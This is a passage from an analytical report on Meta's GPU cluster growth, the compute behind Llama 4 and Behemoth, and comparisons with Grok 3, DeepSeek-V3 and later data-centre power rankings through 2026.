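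The conference abstract may describe the test. Six times the size of the Llama 3 job is exactly 98,304 GPUs, the number in the test, and Salpekar both gave the talk and led the research. But the "100K GPUs used" in the abstract could also refer to a longer job of the same size, since 98,304 is a natural size for a job built from blocks of 8,192.

Both of Meta's numbers can be correct if they describe different jobs or different times. Meta could have pre-trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs over the winter of 2024–25, then either expanded that job to 100,000 or started another of that size that its engineers still called Llama 4. A separate dense model fits the technical papers better, but ZenML describes a single growing workload, which suggests an expansion of Behemoth. Either way, the larger job probably came after Zuckerberg's call, because the cluster had barely come into service by then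 and, according to ZenML, Llama 4 training started on 32,000 GPUs.

Meta has not disclosed which model the large job trained, when it began, how long it lasted or whether any released model benefited from it. The length of the job matters most for judging the strict reading. At the speed Meta measured in its test, 98,304 GPUs running without interruption would match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in ten days, but would complete less than half a percent of it in an hour.

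## What cluster size shows about compute growth and model quality

A cluster's size limits how much compute a company can use on one model, and companies usually stay well below the limit. Meta's largest cluster grew at least fourfold between late 2023 and late 2024, but Behemoth used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Meta's cluster against the trend

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They calculated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. The peak speed of these systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year.

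Meta went from 24,576 H100s in one cluster to somewhere between 100,000 and 129,000 in about a year, or 4.1 to 5.2 times as many. The chip was the same, so peak speed rose by the same factor. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found, that growth would have taken 18 to 22 months.

A single company expands in jumps, while a trend across many companies is smooth, so Meta's seemingly unusual speed is less informative than how its cluster compared with the largest sites of the time. Epoch AI has fitted a trend to the ten record-setting data points since August 2024, measuring each site in H100 equivalents (the combined peak speed of its chips divided by that of one H100). The record grew 3.3 times a year, and the trend line was at about 120,000 on 30 October 2024, the day of Zuckerberg's call. Meta's cluster was therefore about as large as one would expect the world's largest site to be, though it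 was a big step for the company.

Neither growth rate is precise. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of Meta's. When Epoch AI varied its own data to allow for errors in size and date, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

### Behemoth against the trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. At that rate, compute would have grown 3.1-fold in the 256 days between Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B and its preview of Behemoth. Behemoth's increase over Llama 3.1 405B was less than half that, or about twofold on the higher estimate of Behemoth's token count.

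In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute into three factors. The table scales its annual rates to 256 days and compares them with the change from Llama 3.1 405B to Behemoth, assuming 30 trillion tokens:

| Factor | Trend over 256 days | Llama 3.1 405B to Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| Running time | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Speed per chip | 1.27 | 0.98 |
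| All three multiplied | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The trend column comes to less than 3.1 because the earlier analysis used a different set of models, whose compute grew more slowly. Behemoth used more chips than the trend predicted, but its compute fell behind because Meta used the same kind of chip as before and, on this assumption, ran the job for less time. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs could have delivered the full 3.1-fold increase in 34 days of uninterrupted running, so the cluster was not the constraint.

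Such a gap between the size of a cluster and the size of a training run is normal. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Behemoth used a quarter of Meta's cluster. An investor who assumed in October 2024 that a company's next training run would use its whole cluster would have been wrong about most companies, including Meta.

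### The argument for larger clusters

According to Meta, its researchers kept finding that language models improved with more computing power in pre-training, so the company asked its infrastructure teams to build a cluster about ten times larger. Meta's post is first-hand evidence of why it spent the money, but weaker evidence that the extra compute improved its models, because the post gives no test results and Meta had an interest in justifying a very expensive project.

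Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the best example of a strong model trained on a large cluster. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company trained the model on Colossus with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. An early version ranked first in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, treated the result as a sign that more training compute was still a workable way to improve models.

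Grok 3's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* lists 100,000 H100s and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate that relies partly on xAI's statement that Grok 3 used about 15 times the compute of Grok 2. R&D World, citing Wikipedia, gives about 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 GPUs. At the 400 TFLOP/s per GPU that Meta achieved with Llama 3, those hours would produce only 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure would require an average of about 640 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is hard to believe unless xAI used 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns in its analysis of the next model, Grok 4, that xAI's public statements are "often vague". Even the lower figure is more than five times Behemoth's estimated compute.

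### The argument against counting GPUs

Llama 4 shows that a large cluster does not guarantee a strong model. Meta had at least as many H100s as xAI in October 2024 but produced weaker models. Many users found Scout and Maverick disappointing. A version of Maverick came second in Chatbot Arena, but Meta did not release that version, and the released models did poorly on many independent tests.

Behemoth did worse. Meta had announced that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Within weeks, some employees doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to be worth releasing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Fortune (2025), citing the same report, wrote that the release had slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later", and that senior executives blamed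 the Llama 4 team. Meta appears never to have released Behemoth. Fortune (2026) described Maverick as Meta's previous model when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026.

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes Behemoth's failure to poor data, bad coordination and two design choices.

The first design choice concerned attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the tokens before it. The computation it requires rises with the square of the text's length. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers a token at the start of a block could not use anything earlier. Patel and colleagues think this damaged long chains of reasoning, which run across several blocks, and that Meta lacked the tests to detect the damage.

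The other choice was how to assign tokens to experts. Most mixture-of-experts models pick the best experts for each token, which can overload some experts and leave others undertrained. Meta instead picked the best tokens for each expert, which spreads the work evenly over the GPUs. This works in training, when one pass may contain 128,000 tokens to choose from, but it works badly when the finished model writes an answer one token at a time, because there are then hardly any tokens to choose from. Meta changed to the usual method partway through training, and Patel and colleagues believe this gave a clearly worse result than using that method from the start.

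During the run, Meta also switched from public collections of web pages to pages from its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates. Researchers were pursuing competing ideas with nobody to choose between them, and Meta added some features to the model without properly testing them on smaller models.

Patel and colleagues present all this as their belief and name no sources, so the details may be wrong, but their account fits the delay and the executives' reported complaints. None of these problems came from a shortage of GPUs, and Meta's unusual way of assigning tokens would have made its GPUs more productive.

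DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how well a model can perform with much less compute. R&D World reports that its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about two months on 2,000 GPUs, or 28 hours on 100,000. Grok 3 used roughly 70 times as many GPU-hours, but the size of its lead depended on the test. In xAI's own comparison, without extended reasoning, Grok 3 scored 79.9% to DeepSeek-V3's 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 75.4% to 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

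Meta later spent nine months rebuilding its training software, model design and data selection, and said the changes let Muse Spark match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. An efficiency gain of that size is about twice as large as the increase from 24,576 GPUs to 129,000. In April 2026 Muse Spark scored almost three times as high as Maverick on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Part of that difference probably comes from Muse Spark's ability to reason at length before answering, which Maverick lacked.

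### Separating compute from everything else

Llama 4 is poor evidence that scaling failed, because Meta barely increased compute for the models it announced. Even if quality depended entirely on compute, a model trained with 1.4 times the compute of its predecessor should be only a little better. Grok 3 used far more compute than Grok 2, but xAI also had newer data and methods, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

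Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 make a fairer comparison because they took similar amounts of GPU time to train, 2.4 million and 2.8 million hours respectively. Patel and colleagues judged that Meta had fallen behind DeepSeek in open models. Meta's far larger cluster gave Maverick little advantage because Meta used so little of the cluster's GPU time to train it. The comparison is even less favorable to Meta if one counts Behemoth's training, since Meta used Behemoth's outputs to help train Maverick.

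*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of many models, found that greater training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, which it defines by the highest scores on MMLU-Pro. But among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others.

The two results are compatible because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period studied, enough to outweigh almost any difference in skill. A lead as small as Meta's over Colossus, at most 29%, is almost useless for predicting which company will produce the better model.

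Studies like this one also risk circular reasoning. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI has estimated it for several leading models from their test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If a study used those estimates to explain test scores, part of the relationship it found would come from how the estimates were made.

### From GPU counts to gigawatts

By late 2026 people usually compared the largest AI sites by electric power, because the sites no longer all used the same chip. Meta deploys five or six kinds of hardware a year, including chips from NVIDIA and AMD and its own designs. One of its newer units holds 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts. That is nearly 2 kilowatts per GPU, compared with a maximum of 700 watts for an H100, so counting the two chips as equal would make little sense.

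Power is also harder to get. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year, and they expect power to be the main limit on growth through 2030. Outsiders can estimate power, for example from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But power is an imperfect measure of computing because chips keep improving. Leading systems delivered 34% more computing per watt each year between 2019 and 2025, so a megawatt supports more computing in 2026 than it did in 2024.

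Which AI data center is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks sites by IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic is first with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. By computing capacity, Colossus 2 leads with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, almost 12 times Meta's 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027.

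Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, has been the world's largest site twice in Epoch AI's record, with 490,000 H100 equivalents in late February 2026 and 760,000 in late May. Meta describes it as a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several ordinary data centre buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby rented space. In January, GlobeSt (2026) reported that Epoch AI projected the site would pass 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. Prometheus was not among the top three in November, so Epoch AI must have put its IT power at 824 megawatts or less. Epoch AI's usual method of adding cooling and other overheads would bring that to at most 1,150 megawatts. Prometheus therefore seems to be behind the projection, unless Epoch AI counts some of the rented space separately.

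Meta's next cluster, Hyperion, is under construction in Louisiana. Meta expects it to start operating in 2028 and says it could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and that the construction now planned will provide 1,632 megawatts of IT power. Even with cooling added, that is less than half of 5 gigawatts, so Meta's figure is best read as a long-term ambition.

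These rankings are even less informative about any one model than Zuckerberg's figure was, because a data centre need not be a single cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, even when no network joins them. It lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Much of the training work has also moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Patel and colleagues point out that widely separated data centres can contribute to this without running in sync, so the size of any single site matters less.

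Two years after Zuckerberg's claim, Meta has some of the largest sites in the world but not the best models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.
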